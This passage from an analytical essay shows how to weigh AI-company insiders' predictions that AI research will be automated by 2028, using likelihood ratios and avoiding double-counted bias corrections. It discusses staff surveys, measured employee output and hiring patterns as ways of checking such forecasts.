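The signatories also gave no dates or probabilities, so 3.3 shows only how steep the discount for shared opinions can be.

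The insiders' shared information can be strong evidence even when their effective number is low. If a company has a system that can already run its research without people, the prediction of one employee who has watched it work could have a ratio of 50. A thousand colleagues who have watched the same system would add little.

### Ignoring insiders, copying them and correcting twice

Insiders' testimony is some evidence even if it is self-interested, though some readers dismiss it for that reason. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Days after filing confidentially to go public, the company had suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. The critics may be right about the motive, but ignoring the testimony altogether means using a likelihood ratio of exactly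 1. That is correct only if insiders would say the same things just as often when their models were hopeless at research. Some of them would surely stop, if only because customers can try the models too.

The opposite mistake is to adopt an insider's date or probability as one's own. Moving from 20% to Clark's 60% means treating his opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6, and moving to 90% would take a ratio of 36. Clark's estimate also covers a period ending four months after August 2028, concerns what a model will be able to do, and rests mainly on public information that the reader may already have taken into account.

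Another check is whether the predictions' economic implications are plausible. Anthropic ran the answers to its August survey through an economic model. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, against 5.4% for the median US adult's answers. A reader who finds 17% growth implausible has to reject either the model or some of the employees' expectations. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap, and self-reports of time saved were very unreliable in METR's trial.

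The two groups seem to reason similarly about jobs. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong. So a reader can accept the employees' reasoning about the labor market and still doubt their assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

Careful readers are more likely to correct twice for the same bias. The 42% in the calculation above already includes insiders who would predict automation because they own shares, want attention or have absorbed their company's culture. A reader who calculates 33% and then takes off a third "because these people have an interest" ends up with 22%, the same as if the testimony had been almost worthless.

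A reader can make the same mistake with the effective number of opinions. They can treat everything insiders say as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, or give each person a small ratio and combine them with the formula. A ratio for the whole group already allows for its members' influence on one another, so discounting it again for correlation would count that influence twice.

Writing each correction next to the figure it changes makes it easier to avoid counting it twice. A correction for insiders' tendency to predict dates that are too early belongs in the second row of the table of futures, where it raises the chance of hearing "two years" when the truth is four. A reader who also makes the insiders' date two years later before starting the calculation has counted the same tendency twice.

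### Polls that would tell outsiders more

Most of the uncertainty in this calculation comes from not knowing how often insiders would say the same thing if they were wrong. AI companies could reduce it with little effort. In June 2026 the AI researcher Will Depue proposed regular anonymous polls of their staff, with the same questions every time. According to a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog, Clark told the podcaster Ezra Klein that measuring how much AI speeds up research inside his company was one of his priorities for the year. The same reader suggested that outsiders write the survey they would like companies to give their researchers.

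Keeping the questions the same matters because changing the form of a question moved researchers' predicted dates by 17 years in the 2023 survey. If the wording stays the same, its effect is likely to be similar each time, so a change in the answers is more likely to reflect a change in what people have seen. A jump in the months before a company released a new model would be especially interesting, since staff would be reacting to something the public didn't yet have.

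People should also answer before they see what their colleagues think. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that seeing other people's predictions makes a group's answers more alike and can make the group less accurate. This makes an open letter with a public list of names a poor way to poll people, as is an emoji vote in a company chat, where colleagues can usually see the running total.

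An earlier questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for the employee's name, team and when they joined. The last two answers would identify many people even without the name. Knowing who answered lets a company follow the same people over time, but an outside organization could do this by giving each employee a private code and reporting only totals to the employer.

The questionnaire also asked what percentage of their work had involved AI twelve months earlier, with a top answer of "80-100%". Asking every few months would avoid relying on memory. The top band is too wide to measure redundancy well, because whether people are still needed depends on the last fifth of the work. The question also counts any work that involved AI, so an employee could use AI on every task and still do most of the thinking.

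### Strengths and weaknesses of staff surveys

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI has automated AI research, including regular staff surveys. For each kind of task, researchers would say how much AI speeds them up, how many hours a week it saves them, and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher.

The main advantage of surveys is that companies could start them next month. Most companies already survey their staff, and the answers would reveal little to competitors, so there are few excuses for keeping the results secret. Surveys can also compare teams. A company-wide average would hide the difference if AI helped safety researchers much less than the people who make models more capable.

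The main weakness of these surveys is that people judge their own speed badly. Chan and colleagues point out that staff may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it and expect more. A survey could therefore show AI's benefits leveling off only because people had become less excited about it.

The questions can also miss automation that has already happened. Suppose AI saves a researcher ten hours a week on debugging. A year later it does all the debugging, and she no longer thinks of that as part of her job. When she reports how many hours AI saves her on her tasks, she leaves out debugging, so her answer falls even though AI does more of the work. The survey may also miss new tasks, such as reading records of what agents did overnight.

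None of the sample questions is about when the respondents expect to become redundant. The closest is about how much they expect AI to speed up progress over the next six months. Because that question has a deadline, an outsider could score the answers if the company also said how it would measure progress.

### Pairing answers with measured output

Chan and colleagues recommend combining surveys with other measures, because each has different faults. Software could record how researchers divide their time between writing code, planning experiments and checking AI's work. This would show a shift toward supervision that people might not report. However, it raises privacy problems and can't record thinking done away from a computer.

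The number of researchers a company employs is easier to count, but it can be misleading. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable just before full automation, because people will be doing the few tasks that delay everything else. Headcount could therefore stay high, or even rise, until shortly before researchers become redundant, so continued hiring is weak evidence against the 2028 claim.

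Anthropic has published measurements of its employees' output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff were producing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts per person. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways. It still doesn't prove that the tools caused the whole increase, because people may adopt a tool when they have work that suits it.

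Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they built tools to monitor the agents instead. People are close to redundant if they can stop checking without losing quality, but they are still a meaningful part of the work if quality falls. A company could test this by leaving a random sample of agents' research unchecked and having experts grade it later. This would come closer to settling the 2028 claim than asking people how they feel.

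*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) advises people who want to know how AI will change ordinary jobs to watch a company like Anthropic instead of listening to expert predictions. That is good advice about the present, but using 2026 output to predict 2028 requires an assumption about how the trend will continue. Measured output is more useful for checking the people who make predictions. If employees who report a fourfold speedup turn out to produce 1.6 times as much, outsiders can lower the next survey's estimates accordingly.

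### Probabilities and personal decisions

Companies could ask staff for probabilities on questions that will soon have answers, such as whether Anthropic will report by next June that Claude leads more than half of its research. After a few years, readers could estimate the likelihood ratio from the record of these predictions instead of guessing it. Suppose insiders had predicted 80% of the developments that happened on time and 30% of those that didn't. The ratio for a similar prediction would be 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which would raise a reader's probability from 20% to 40%. The record would be only a guide to the 2028 claim, which describes a bigger event than any of those in the questions.

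People's private decisions can show whether they believe what they say, but we can't tell from a researcher's pension contributions whether he believes AI will soon replace him. Someone who expects to lose his salary in two years has a reason to save more, though he has less reason if he also thinks AI will make everyone rich or kill everyone.

Some choices are easier to interpret. A researcher who starts a four-year project that only she could finish probably expects to be useful for longer than two years. Another who turns down a management course because "there will be nobody to manage" is giving something up because of her belief. Pollsters could ask researchers about such choices and the reasons for them.

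Employers' hiring decisions are also evidence. Companies wait years to benefit from training a junior researcher, so one that expected to need no researchers by 2028 would have little reason to hire many now. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers increasingly look for judgment and autonomy over technical knowledge. These findings fit the view that researchers will soon be redundant, but they fit equally well with the view that AI has taken over beginners' tasks and experienced people will be needed for a long time. On their own, they should hardly change the 20% estimate.
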